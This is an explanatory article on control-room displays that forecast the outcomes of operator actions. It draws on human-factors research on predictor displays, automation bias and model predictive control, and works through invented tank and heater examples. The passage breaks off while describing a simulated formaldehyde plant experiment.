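# Control-room displays that forecast the outcomes of options, and human oversight of AI decision support

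## What changes when the screen shows forecasts of options

In a control room, a few people run a large physical system, such as a refinery, an electricity grid or a railway network, mostly through screens. Software does much of the minute-to-minute work, and the people watch it, adjust it and step in when it fails. Traditionally the screens have shown the system's present state, such as the pressure in a vessel, the current in a cable or the position of a train. Some newer tools also show what is likely to happen next for each action the operator could take. A grid operator with an overloaded line might see a table of possible switching actions, with a model's forecast of the load on the line after each one.

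An option forecast is a model's prediction of what will happen if the operator takes a particular action, including doing nothing. The tools that produce these forecasts are a kind of decision-support tool, which is software that informs or advises an operator who still decides and acts. Option forecasts matter for human oversight because they change what the operator has to check. Live data, meaning current measurements and alarms that no model has projected forward, can be wrong if a sensor fails. An option forecast can be wrong even when every sensor works, because it also depends on a model of the plant and that model's assumptions.

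### The work in a control room

Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, describe grid operators' work from the perspective of RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage grid. Operators monitor power flows on the lines, schedule maintenance around them, and try to avoid the congestion that leads to blackouts. They can switch connections to reroute power, change what some power stations produce, cut consumption by a few percent, or draw on batteries. Their information is spread across dozens of screens because control rooms have responded to each change in the grid by adding applications.

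Nobody can read all of that continuously, so control rooms rely on alarms. An alarm sounds and adds a line to a list when a measurement crosses a set limit.

Automatic controllers do most of the correcting. In an example from Packt's *Prescribing Action*, an operator has to start a pump whenever the level in a chemical tank gets low. The first step of automation is a control loop that measures the level and adjusts a valve by itself, though a person still chooses the level it should hold, called the set point. A very common type of controller, the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, calculates its correction from the current gap between the measurement and the set point, the total gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. Nimmo (2007), in *Future of Supervisory Systems in Process Industries*, dates the start of computer control to the early 1970s. Those early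 computers had little memory and few outputs, and they influenced the plant by changing the set points of the PID controllers beneath them.

The control loops absorb ordinary disturbances, alarms mark those the loops haven't managed, and the operator deals with these and decides what the loops should aim for. The operator's role is supervisory control, in which a person monitors automation, sets its goals and steps in when needed. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, divides it into six functions: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it as it carries out the instructions, discovering when it has failed or finished, intervening in emergencies, and learning from experience.

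Option forecasts matter at least as much for planning as for the monitoring and intervening that discussions of oversight tend to emphasize. In Sheridan's account, an operator who understands a process can run mental experiments on it to find out which action is likely to work before trying any. At the time of Marot and colleagues' paper, grid operators had simulation tools to help with this, but they mostly searched for a remedy by hand and from experience, then used the simulator to check it.

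In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) compared decisions in electricity, rail and air traffic networks and found that they have much in common, though their consequences differ. Rail dispatchers reroute and reschedule trains after a delay or an infrastructure fault. Air traffic controllers help keep aircraft safely apart, and the main limit on an airspace's capacity is how much traffic the controllers can monitor.

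### Four displays for one tank

An invented example makes the displays easier to compare. A tank holds solvent, with nitrogen above the liquid to keep air out. As a pump draws off the solvent, the gas has more room and its pressure drops unless more nitrogen comes in. The usual nitrogen supply isn't keeping up, and the pressure is 1.20 bar and falling by 0.02 bar a minute. The low alarm is set at 1.00 bar, roughly the pressure of the outside air, because air could leak in below that point.

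With live data alone, the operator sees a pressure of 1.20 bar, the pump speed, the flow in the nitrogen lines, and perhaps a curve of the last half hour. The operator has to work out mentally that the pressure is 0.20 bar above the alarm limit and falling by 0.02 bar a minute, so the alarm will sound in 10 minutes. Then the operator has to think of remedies and work out what each would do to the pressure.

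A predicted trend replaces the first of those sums. The display extends the pressure curve into the future, assuming that nobody acts, and the line reaches 1.00 bar at the ten-minute mark. How useful this is depends on the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead the model predicts. With a five-minute horizon, the line would stop at 1.10 bar without crossing a limit.

A display of option forecasts has a row for each action:

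- Do nothing, and the pressure reaches the alarm in 10 minutes.
- Open a further nitrogen valve by hand (with a command from the console, that is), and the pressure settles at 1.15 bar and stays there.
- Slow the pump, and the pressure falls by only 0.005 bar a minute, which gives 40 minutes until the alarm but costs output in the meantime.

The forecast horizon also matters. With the pump slowed, a 30-minute forecast would show the tank at 1.05 bar and no alarm, and the two remedies would seem more alike than they are.

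The last kind of display recommends an action, such as opening the nitrogen valve. It may or may not show the forecasts behind the recommendation. Without them, the operator can't tell whether the slower pump was one of the options evaluated, or what has to be true of the plant for the advice to work.

Designers disagree about how far a tool should go in this direction. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, which they call the first AI-based decision-support tool to enter the control room of a transmission system operator (a company that runs a high-voltage grid). It follows an approach called evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the person. They contrast this with tools whose recommendations the operator can only accept or reject.

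### Where the displays fit in two older schemes

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each stage a little or a lot. The tank's control loops already automate much of the action by moving valves, but with live data alone, almost none of the decision selection is automated. They argue that designers should choose how much to automate with care, because automation changes the work people do as well as taking over some of it.

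Live data belong to the first stage and a predicted trend to the second. Option forecasts belong partly to the second and partly to the third, because the predictions are analysis, but the person or system that listed the options had already begun the selection. A recommendation lies well inside the third stage. With all of these displays, the operator keeps control of the fourth stage, or at least of the decision to start it.

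The other scheme describes the person's situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* traces the formal definition to a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher. For the tank, the first level is seeing that the pressure is at 1.20 bar and falling, the second is understanding that the nitrogen supply isn't keeping up with the pump, and the third is expecting the alarm in 10 minutes.

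| Display | What the tank's operator sees | Stage of automation | Level of awareness it helps most | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live data | 1.20 bar, pump speed, nitrogen flow | Acquiring information | Noticing | Project the pressure, think of remedies, predict their effects |
| Predicted trend | 1.00 bar in 10 minutes if nobody acts | Analysing it | Anticipating, for one future | Think of remedies, predict their effects |
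| Option forecasts | Alarm in 10 minutes; or steady at 1.15 bar; or alarm in 40 minutes with less output | Analysing it, and the start of selecting | Anticipating, for several futures | Judge the forecasts and choose |
| Recommendation | "Open the nitrogen valve" | Selecting a decision | None directly | Accept or refuse |

A display can supply the answer that belongs to the third level of awareness without giving the operator the understanding that belongs to the second. An operator who reads "1.15 bar" in a table has a correct expectation if the model is right, but may not know why the pressure would settle there. Not knowing why also makes it harder to notice when the pressure doesn't settle there.

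Both schemes simplify what happens in a working control room. In a published reply to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning accept his point that models of automation built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match what people observe in practice. The stages are still a convenient way to sort displays, but it takes measurement to find out whether operators do better or worse when they move from one row of the table to the next.

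### When the valve is stuck

Suppose the nitrogen valve is stuck shut and nobody knows. The operator compares the options, chooses the valve, and sends the command to open it. The model treats the valve as open once the command is sent, so its forecast still ends at 1.15 bar, but the pressure in the tank keeps falling by 0.02 bar a minute.

For the first two and a half minutes, the pressure reading is little help because it falls from 1.20 to 1.15 bar, as forecast. The fault shows in the nitrogen line, where the flow should have jumped but stays at zero. An operator who checks the flow immediately and slows the pump still has almost 40 minutes. Waiting until the pressure reaches 1.15 bar leaves 30 minutes, and waiting five minutes leaves 20, so each minute of delay takes away four of the minutes that slowing the pump would have provided. A tool that restarts its calculation from the latest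 pressure makes things worse, because every new forecast also ends at 1.15 bar.

Before the command, the flow reading could not have revealed the fault, because a working valve that is closed and a valve that is stuck shut both let through no nitrogen. Option forecasts in general have a similar limit. As long as nobody acts, the operator can check the forecast for doing nothing by comparing the pressure with the forecast line. The forecast for any other action can be checked only if somebody takes that action, so until then the operator can judge it only by the record of earlier occasions.

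The problem already appears in Sheridan's 1984 diagrams, which show an operator with a mental model of the process beside a decision aid with a computer model of the same process. Each receives its own set of measurements, which can include some that the other lacks. In the tank example, the operator receives the flow reading but the forecasting model doesn't.

With option forecasts, the main change in the operator's job is judging a computer's prediction of how the tank will behave instead of working it out mentally from live data. To judge the prediction well, the operator has to know that it assumes the valve opens and that the live nitrogen flow reading could contradict this assumption. The operator then has to check that reading when the screen already shows a satisfactory answer.

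Sheridan offers a way to say more exactly what is wrong with the forecast. He distinguishes a model's knowledge from its calibration. Knowledge, in his sense, is only a matter of how specific the model's expectations are: a model that singles out one state from four has 2 bits of it (the base-2 logarithm of 4), whether or not it has singled out the true one. Calibration is how well the expectations correspond to the truth, or to another model's expectations. One of his measures of poor calibration is the relative entropy

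$$C=\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of state $i$ according to the model and $q_i$ the probability according to the reference, in this case the truth. If the valve really is stuck, then $q$ is 1 for "stuck" and 0 for everything else, and the sum shrinks to $\log_2(1/p)$, with $p$ the model's probability for "stuck". A model that gives the stuck valve one chance in four scores 2 bits of error. One chance in fifty makes it about 5.6 bits.

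The measure goes to infinity when the probability is zero. Sheridan thinks this is right, because no amount of evidence can raise the probability of something a model has treated as impossible. The tank's forecast has this problem. Its model has no state for a stuck valve, so the flow could stay at zero all afternoon without changing the forecast, and a person has to correct it.

### Automation bias and over-trust

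Researchers who study whether people make that correction use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for and weighing of information. This bias can lead to commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong output despite available information that contradicts it, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not point it out.

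The operator makes a commission error if they keep relying on the forecast of 1.15 bar while the flow reading shows zero. Sending the command to the stuck valve was not yet an error of this kind, because nothing contradicted the forecast at that moment and a careful operator might well have done the same. For the same reason, when an experiment gives people a deliberately faulty aid, the number who follow it means little unless they had some way of knowing it was wrong.

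An omission error could occur if a bearing in the pump overheats. The tool forecasts only the pressure, so every row looks the same as it would with a healthy pump. An operator who has stopped scanning the other readings because the forecasts seem to cover the situation will miss the rising temperature.

Over-trust is relying on an aid more than its reliability warrants, so one bad outcome doesn't establish it. If the forecast for the nitrogen valve comes true 99 times in 100, trying the valve first is reasonable even on the day it sticks. Not checking the flow reading is harder to defend, because the check takes a few seconds and air could get into the tank when the forecast is wrong.

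Operators can also rely on a forecast too little, for example by disbelieving a sound one and spending four of the ten minutes redoing the arithmetic. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that evaluative AI mitigates both over-reliance and under-reliance because operators keep using their own expertise. Their reasoning is plausible, but it is a prediction about how people will behave, which a description of the design can't confirm.

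### What there is to gain, and what to lose

The argument for option forecasts starts with the difficulty of working without them. Marot and colleagues complain that existing grid tools solve for one snapshot of the grid at a time, so operators must anticipate the results of a series of actions on their own. They expect the data operators must consider to grow by two or three orders of magnitude as the grid becomes less predictable. It can take an operator months to learn a different system. Novices can become so absorbed in making sense of a situation that they miss new information, while experts decide quickly and sometimes overlook what is unusual. A model's forecast therefore has to be more accurate than the projection of a busy operator with other alarms to handle, which can also be wrong. The questions are whether it is more accurate in the situations operators really meet, and whether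 they make better decisions as a result.

Forecasts of options can also help operators weigh trade-offs. Textbook optimisation uses a function that ranks every possible outcome, but Sheridan thinks that real operators almost never have one. They have a sense of better and worse, and they often don't know what is achievable. He describes a procedure by Wierzbicki and colleagues for this situation. The user names a result that would be welcome, the computer returns the best achievable result in that direction, and the user tries again with a different wish until satisfied. A table of option forecasts does something similar in one step. The tank's operator may not know how much output 40 minutes are worth until both figures are on the screen. If the table had a column for pressure but none for output, slowing the pump would look like a weaker version of opening the valve, and an operator who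 chose it would not see its effect on output. So it matters which consequences a display includes, and whether operators give weight to the ones it leaves out.

Earlier action may be the largest benefit of forecasts on a power grid. Switching a line is quick, as Marot and colleagues note, but starting up a power station can take a few hours. Some remedies are therefore available only if the operator begins before the trouble arrives. To establish this benefit, researchers would have to show that operators with forecasts act sooner, and count the times they acted against a problem that was never going to happen.

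The first worry about forecasts is that people who have them will watch the plant less. Marot and colleagues, who want an AI assistant for the grid, rank over-reliance and the loss of skill among the most damaging pitfalls for control rooms. They warn that persuasive recommendations could gradually erode staff expertise, with potentially catastrophic results when the system fails. The danger may be smaller with option forecasts, which leave the operator more to do than recommendations. But it may not be, because judging a row in a table gives less practice than working out the row. Sheridan also cites a finding by Rouse that people who search for faults look for evidence that confirms their guess and pay little attention to evidence against it. Operators may treat a forecast of 1.15 bar much as they would a guess of their own, and show the same bias.

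The tank's table also omits some options, such as stopping the pump altogether or sending a technician to look at the valve. An operator who starts from the table's three options may not think of any others, and finding out how often that happens would take a test with a good option missing from the list. Operators who start from live data may well think of too few remedies too, since they have to come up with all of them themselves.

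A forecast can be wrong because it depends on an assumption the display doesn't show, as with the stuck valve, and a model can also go wrong in other ways. The designer could print the assumption in the row, for example "holds at 1.15 bar if the valve opens; check the nitrogen flow". That would help operators who read it, but it is also unknown whether they would keep reading such notes after the valve had opened as expected a hundred times.

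Much of the disagreement is about what operators do with the attention that a forecast frees. An operator who no longer has to work out how fast the pressure is changing has time to check the nitrogen flow, and might notice the stuck valve sooner than one who is still calculating. The operator might equally spend that time on the next alarm. An experiment could test which happens by giving trained operators the same plant with the same hidden fault, showing some only live data and others live data plus option forecasts, and recording when each operator first looks at the flow.

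## Predicted trends in chemical plants and refineries

Since about 1960, researchers have compared people who control a system using only live data with people who can also see where the system is heading. Most of the displays tested showed a predicted trend, but a few let people try out alternatives before committing to one. Much of this work used simulated aircraft, spacecraft and submarines. *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks* (Goillau, 1978), a doctoral thesis at Loughborough University of Technology in England, extended the work to industrial processes with a review and five experiments.

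### Why slow processes are hard to control by hand

A chemical vessel can take minutes to respond to a valve. Suppose a vessel is 10 degrees too cold, and each turn of its steam valve eventually adds 5 degrees, but the thermometer shows no change for the first four minutes. Two turns would correct the temperature. An operator who makes two turns, sees no change after two minutes and makes two more will end up with a vessel 10 degrees too hot. The operator can easily make the same mistake when cooling it.

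In the laboratory studies that Goillau reviews, beginners at simple process tasks made a large first correction, oscillated around the target, and then held it. The oscillation disappeared with practice. Crossman and Cooke, who had people control the temperature of a water bath, found that an experienced controller could make accurate adjustments without watching the result. Skilled operators seem to predict in their heads how the process will behave, as in Sheridan's mental experiments, and act on that prediction. They also check the instruments less often than beginners, which saves effort as long as their predictions are right.

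People are much worse at predicting how a process will change when it is complicated and they have only an abstract display. They have trouble detecting gradual changes in speed, and their estimates get worse the longer they go without a new reading. Rouse asked people to estimate the next point in a series, at a pace slow enough that reaction time didn't matter. They did better than formulas that extended the past points, but much worse than a model with a perfect memory of the series. The model that matched them best had a limited memory and some random error in its readings.

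Delay can also make the right action look wrong at the time. To warm a vessel quickly, the operator has to open the valve further than its final position, then start closing it while the vessel is still too cold.

### A fast model beside the real plant

Goillau credits Kelley, an American researcher, with inventing the predictor display in 1958. Sensors pass the plant's current state to a model, which simulates what the plant will do next, much faster than real time. The display draws the result as a curve, and the model restarts from the latest measurements. In one version Kelley described, the model ran 500 times faster than real time and restarted 50 times a second. Each reset took one millisecond, which left 19 milliseconds per run, enough to cover the next 9.5 seconds.

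The model can be crude. The simplest kind ignores how the plant works and extends its recent movement, using the first few terms of a Taylor series:

$$y(t+\tau)\approx y(t)+\dot y(t)\,\tau+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ddot y(t)\,\tau^2$$

Here $y(t)$ is the present measurement, $\dot y$ its rate of change, $\ddot y$ the rate of change of $\dot y$, and $\tau$ the time ahead. The first two terms give the straight-line forecast in which the solvent tank's pressure fell from 1.20 bar to 1.00 bar in ten minutes. A better model includes the plant's response to its controls. The most elaborate models also include outside disturbances that the designers can foresee, and their forecasts can reach furthest ahead.

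A forecast also depends on what the operator is expected to do. In on-line prediction, the model receives the same control settings as the plant, and the curve shows what will happen if they stay the same. If the operator moves a valve, the curve responds at once, but the real valve has moved too. In exploratory prediction, the operator's settings go only to the model at first and reach the plant when the operator commits to them. So on-line prediction produces a predicted trend, while exploratory prediction produces option forecasts, usually one at a time.

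Warner compared exploratory and on-line prediction in a simulated control task and found exploratory prediction slightly better when people had enough time to use it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Goillau thinks on-line prediction is generally better when a decision is urgent.

In the 1950s, predictor displays competed with "quickened" displays, which are closer to a recommendation. A quickened display combines position, speed and acceleration into one error signal, which the operator tries to bring to zero. People learn to use it quickly and control well with it. But they can't see where the system is or where it is going, and may mistake the error signal for a measurement. Quickening also fails in any situation its designers didn't plan for. In the experiments Goillau cites, people did reliably better with true predictor displays than with quickened ones.

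Kelley and Prosin later made a display that compared earlier predictions with what the system had done. A gap between the two meant that the system no longer behaved like the model. In simulations, the display helped operators notice such changes sooner and judge their size more accurately. At the solvent tank, such a display would have kept the old forecast on the screen, so the operator could have seen the pressure fall below it. Goillau knew of no practical application of the technique.

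### Planning ahead in a steelworks

Researchers tested exploratory prediction early on in steelworks. Before a mill can roll steel ingots, workers reheat them in ovens called soaking pits, and a scheduler decides which ingots go into which pit. The mill is expensive to run, so hot ingots should arrive at a steady pace. Ketteringham and O'Brien built a computer system that showed schedulers the predicted consequences of a plan. In simulation trials, the mill rolled 10.5% more ingots per shift with the system.

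In the real steelworks, the increase was very small. The system worked, but schedulers often had to abandon plans because ingots didn't arrive or pits didn't come free at the forecast times. Breakdowns and poor coordination between neighbouring departments were partly to blame. The simulation had included breakdowns but not poor coordination, because members of the research team had played the other workers. In the real plant, the soaking pit controller didn't even have a direct line to the person running the rolling mill.

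Laios then studied uncertainty in a smaller, laboratory version of the task. Students made significantly better schedules when they could plan on the screen with exact arrival times, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant when the times were moderately uncertain. Under uncertainty, it helped to show the interval in which each ingot might arrive instead of a single estimated time. Narrowing those intervals by about 20% with further calculation did not help any more.

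Goillau continued this work with 36 students and four simulated pits. The students had to deliver a hot ingot every five minutes, and could "test load" a pit to see when an ingot would be ready before loading it for real. Each group of 12 had a forecast horizon of 10, 20 or 35 minutes, and each student worked under low, medium and high uncertainty about arrivals.

A longer horizon reduced scheduling errors only when arrivals were nearly certain. The students tested more plans under medium uncertainty than under low uncertainty, but still made more errors. Under high uncertainty, they tested fewer plans and made fewer errors than under medium uncertainty. Goillau's explanation is that they stopped planning from unreliable information and followed simple rules instead, using the screen mainly as a memory aid. Four students who hardly used the test loads still did well. Every group had the test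 loads, so the experiment can't show whether they helped, but it suggests that trying more options doesn't necessarily lead to better choices.

In a second scheduling study, 15 students arranged wooden blocks that represented jobs in an engineering workshop. Those who could plan all 40 hours at once kept the machines busy for a few percentage points more of the time than those who had to plan 10 or 20 hours at a time, but they didn't finish significantly more jobs. The job times were fixed and known, as in the soaking-pit condition where longer horizons had helped.

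### A simulated reactor and a pair of meters

Goillau's next two experiments concerned continuous control, where the operator adjusts flows and temperatures. The first used a simulated stirred-tank reactor, a vessel in which ingredients flow in, mix and react while the product flows out. Participants used sliders to control the inflow, outflow and heating or cooling. The reactor made the most product when it was full and at 50 degrees, and none below 25 or above 75 degrees.

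Sixteen students and research workers ran five-minute trials with no prediction, with a Taylor-series predictor, and with a "perfect predictor" that ran the simulation ahead of real time. Both predictors drew a curve of the forecast temperature over the next minute. Half the participants had trained with a predictor. For half, the temperature of the incoming liquid varied randomly.

Participants were scored on the total amount of product they made. They made significantly less with the Taylor-series curve than with no prediction, because the curve exaggerated small fluctuations and swung about. One person coped by imagining a line through the middle of the swings. Even the perfect predictor did not significantly increase output compared with no prediction. Without the random variations, the temperature drifted towards 50 degrees by itself once the reaction had started, so there was little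 to predict. When the variations were present, average output was higher with the perfect predictor than without it, but only eight people were in that condition and the difference could easily have been chance. Participants who had trained with a predictor also made more on average, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Eleven of the sixteen nevertheless found the perfect predictor easiest to work with. An operator's preference for a forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecast improves their control.

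Two participants asked for a prediction of how fast the reactor was making product, because that was their goal and temperature was only a means to it. Goillau agreed that a predictor would probably help most if it related directly to the goal. He continued the work with experienced operators on a partly simulated semi-batch reactor, with real plant equipment and a chart recorder that drew predictions. He measured the percentage of material converted, the calculated profit, and how steadily the operators held the predicted variable.

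A simpler task came between those two reactors. Fifteen undergraduates had to keep two pointers between 45 and 55 on a scale of 100 while random disturbances, which changed about every ten seconds, pushed the pointers away. They could see only one pointer at a time and pressed a button to switch. Three groups of five worked with slow, moderate or fast systems. Each person did 21 five-minute trials, covering different levels of disturbance, both kinds of predictor, and forecast horizons of 0, 5, 15 and 30 seconds.

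Prediction clearly helped here. On the slow system, participants kept the pointers almost entirely within limits with 30 seconds of either kind of prediction, so the crude Taylor-series curve worked as well as the perfect predictor. On the fast system, performance did not differ significantly between lengths of the Taylor-series curve, including no curve at all. The perfect predictor still helped, but its best horizon depended on the disturbances. Goillau put it at about 23 seconds when they were small, 15 when they were moderate and 10 when they were large. He suggests that the far end of the curve became too inaccurate to use because the model couldn't predict the next disturbance.

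Without the predictor, people tended to push the sliders from one extreme to the other, but with more than five seconds of perfect prediction, they made small adjustments around the middle. A forecast can therefore prevent the over-correction that delay causes, at least when the model is accurate.

In both tasks, the perfect predictor's model was identical to the simulated plant. It could miss a coming disturbance, but it could not be wrong about how the plant worked, unlike the solvent tank's model, which was wrong about the valve. The participants were mostly students, the groups were small, and Goillau treats his statistical results as indications. The findings on forecast horizons are still useful for design. In a plant with frequent disturbances, operators might keep better control with a curve that reaches twenty minutes ahead than with one that reaches an hour, even though the longer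 curve looks more informative.

The students' meters stood alone, but a plant operator usually works from a schematic, a drawing of the vessels and pipes with live data beside them. In *Predictive Displays for a Process-Control Schematic Interface*, Yin, Wickens and colleagues (2015) studied predictions for that kind of screen. One reason to put forecasts on a schematic is that the readings that could contradict them would be close by. On a schematic of the solvent tank, the forecast of 1.15 bar could sit a few centimetres from the zero reading for the nitrogen line. If the forecast were on a separate page of trends, the operator would have to think of looking for the nitrogen reading.

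### When the controller makes the forecast

All these displays gave the forecast to a person, who then moved the controls. In model predictive control (MPC), an automatic controller uses the forecast to set the controls. *Industrial Model Predictive Control* (Badgwell and Qin, 2002) defines MPC as a class of algorithms that use an explicit model of the process to calculate a series of control settings with the best predicted result. According to *Model Predictive Control* (Bemporad, Ricker and Owen), the method became popular in the 1970s in oil refineries, which often run at their limits, such as with a valve fully open. *MPC* (Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou) describes linear MPC as the process industry's technology of choice for controlling several variables together within limits.

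An invented heater is enough to show one cycle. Its outlet is 6 degrees too cold, and the controller acts every five minutes. Let $y$ be how many degrees the outlet has warmed since the start, and $u$ how many percentage points the fuel valve has opened. The model is

$$y_{k+1}=0.5\,y_k+u_k$$

where $k$ counts the five-minute steps. With the valve held 3 points further open, the outlet would eventually warm by the required 6 degrees. The valve can move by at most 4 points in one step, and the forecast horizon is three steps, or 15 minutes.

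1. *Measure.* The outlet hasn't warmed yet, so $y$ is 0.
2. *Predict.* The model gives the result of any series of valve settings. Holding the valve at 3 points would warm the outlet by 3 degrees after five minutes, 4.5 after ten and 5.25 after fifteen.
3. *Optimise.* The controller looks for the series that keeps the outlet closest to the target, by making the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The answer is 4, 4 and then 3 points, which gives 4, 6 and 6 degrees.
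4. *Apply the first move.* The valve opens by 4 points. The other two settings are only a plan.
5. *Repeat.* Five minutes later, the controller takes a new measurement and calculates a new plan.

The plan opens the valve past its final position of 3 points and closes it again later, which operators find difficult. A real controller does this for many variables at once, and often accounts for the cost of fuel and the value of the product.

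Suppose that after five minutes the outlet has warmed by 3 degrees instead of 4 because colder liquid has come in. A common remedy is to assume the disturbance will continue and subtract 1 degree in each later step of the model. The new plan is 5.5, 4 and 4 points. An operator who remembers the first plan expects the valve to stay at 4 points and then start closing, but sees it open further. The controller is working properly, but the operator cannot tell without knowing about the colder liquid.

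Now suppose the fuel valve is stuck. After five minutes the outlet hasn't warmed, and the calculation treats the missing 4 degrees as a disturbance. The next command is 8 points, then 12, and the commands keep rising by 4 points a step until they reach fully open. Each forecast shows the outlet warming by 4 degrees in the next five minutes, but it never does. As at the solvent tank, the model has no state for a stuck valve, so the calculation attributes the error to something else. Here, though, the controller also acts on the mistake every five minutes without anyone's approval. If the valve suddenly comes free, the heater will get far too much fuel.

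### What operators can see of the controller's plan

The heater has one temperature to control and one valve to adjust. *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, describes a refinery controller that has to hold 20 to 30 variables at a set point or within limits. It can adjust only six to eight others, mostly valves. It can measure two or three more, such as the air temperature, but can't influence them. With so few valves, the controller can't bring every variable to an exact value, so it keeps many of them within a range and moves them inside it.

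An operator may want to know why a valve is opening. The reason could be a temperature near its limit at the other end of the unit, or a small saving on fuel. One screen in the slides has some of the information needed to find out, in a table with 15 rows for the variables to control and 11 columns for the variables that influence them. Each entry shows how strongly the column affects the row. To trace a valve movement, the operator has to find the right column, see which rows it affects, and then check on other pages which of those variables is near a limit.

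Another screen shows the temperature of a catalyst bed. Its present value is 579.3, the predicted steady value is 581.36 and the upper limit is 600. The bed should therefore warm by about 2 degrees and settle well below the limit, but this forecast appears among some thirty other entries, many of them tuning settings. One of these is a "linear objective coefficient" of −1.00. In this controller, a negative coefficient means that the optimiser is set to maximise the variable. An operator who doesn't know that convention could watch the bed warm up without realising that the controller was designed to raise its temperature.

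In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) began with a cognitive task analysis, a structured study of what people have to notice, know and decide in a job. They found that operators' displays relied on tables of numbers, and they designed a decision-support tool for supervising model predictive controllers (MPC). The MIT slides, which cite their paper, show a refinery display redesigned around the operator's main tasks.

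For monitoring, the display has an overview with alerts, small graphs of each variable's recent history, and the history of the optimisation. For diagnosis, it draws each variable as a symbol on a scale. The symbol shows the limits set by the operator and the wider limits set by the engineers, and it changes when the variable nears or passes the operator's limit. Other marks show whether the controller is pushing the variable up, pushing it down or moving it towards a preferred value. For the catalyst bed, the display replaces the number −1.00 with a mark that the operator can read at a glance.

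This mostly helps with understanding, the level of situation awareness that a bare forecast can skip. An operator who sees which limit is holding the controller back can work out what it is likely to do next and notice when its behaviour doesn't fit. The display would eventually show signs of the stuck fuel valve too, because it marks valves that are fully open or fully closed. But the mark would appear only after the commands had reached their maximum, and a valve can be fully open for good reasons, so the operator would still have to check whether any extra fuel was flowing.

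Elnawawi, who studied ways to visualise MPC, notes that large controllers are often much harder to diagnose than small ones with the existing static displays.

### One plan or several

Even a clear display of the controller's plan shows only one future. To find it, the controller compared many possible series of valve settings, but the operator sees only the winner. A display of option forecasts for the heater would show some of the others as well:

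| Fuel valve over the next 15 minutes | Warming after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 degrees | 0 degrees | 0 degrees |
| Open by 3 points and hold | 3 degrees | 4.5 degrees | 5.25 degrees |
| Controller's plan (4, 4, then 3 points) | 4 degrees | 6 degrees | 6 degrees |

The controller's plan has the lowest sum of squared errors, the measure it was given to minimize. The gentler option comes within a degree of the target after fifteen minutes and moves the valve only once. An operator who knows that the heater's tubes are old and that sudden changes in firing strain them might prefer the gentler option. If the screen shows only the controller's plan, the operator can see that the outlet temperature will reach its target in ten minutes but has no reason to ask how much worse a slower approach would perform.

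People supervising an MPC system rarely choose valve settings. They usually change a limit or a target, take one valve away from the controller, or switch the controller off. To forecast the results of those actions, the fast model has to include the controller as well as the plant, because the controller will respond to the change. Goillau had already described this arrangement as a form of prediction for supervisory control. The redesigned display in the MIT OpenCourseWare slides includes a "what-if" function among its interaction tools, and the slides describe what-ifs as a form of preview.

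Process companies were working on what-if forecasts in the 1970s. Goillau reports that the chemical company ICI was developing a program for a plant with long delays and little storage. An operator could type in a change in production and see the predicted levels in five storage tanks up to 12 hours ahead. The operator could use this, for example, to plan a shutdown without emptying or overfilling any of the tanks. British Gas was developing a program to forecast the state of the national gas grid 24 hours ahead and show the results of simulations.

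Almost forty years later, Schwartz, Ikuma and Harvey (2015) examined the displays and interviewed the operators in a group of petrochemical control rooms for *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations*. None of the systems they reviewed helped operators make decisions. The displays supplied data, and the operators had to put it together themselves. This finding covers only the sites they visited, but it suggests that the slow spread of these tools has causes other than the difficulty of building a fast model.

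One possible cause is the effort of using a what-if function. The operator has to think of an option, enter it, wait for the result and remember it while trying the next. Several of the students at the simulated soaking pits stopped using their test loads when they could see only ten minutes ahead, and did the sums in their heads. A tool that generates the options removes most of that work, but the operator then depends on it for the list of options as well as the forecasts.

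## An AI adviser in a simulated formaldehyde plant

A tool that generates options for the operator can also compare them and show only the one it rates best. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, built such an adviser for a simulated chemical plant and tested it with 48 volunteers, most of them students. Its model forecasts the results of possible actions up to ten minutes ahead, but the operator sees only a recommendation. The experiment therefore shows how people use advice derived from forecasts, but not how well they would choose by comparing the forecasts themselves.

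### The plant and its three faults

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde by reacting methanol with air, and produces 10,000 kilograms of a 30% solution an hour. It has six sections, from the methanol tank to the absorber, where water takes up the product. The plant has 80 alarms with different priorities, and the simulator adds some irrelevant nuisance alarms.

Participants worked at three screens. One gave an overview of the plant, another showed close-up drawings of its sections, and the third had an alarm list, a production graph and written procedures for each alarm. For 25 participants, but not the other 23, the third screen also had a box with the adviser's suggestions. The experiment therefore compares procedures alone with procedures plus an adviser, and no group worked from live data alone.

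Each participant faced three faults:

1. *The pressure controller fails.* The methanol tank works like the solvent tank, with nitrogen above the liquid. The nitrogen stops flowing while the pump keeps drawing off methanol, so the pressure falls. The participant has to switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set the flow.
2. *The nitrogen supply fails.* The participant has to switch to a backup supply, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime.
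3. *A temperature controller fails.* Adjusting the cooling water by hand doesn't help. The participant has to call a supervisor, who sends someone into the plant to fix the problem, and must keep the reactor from overheating until then. Many alarms sound at once.

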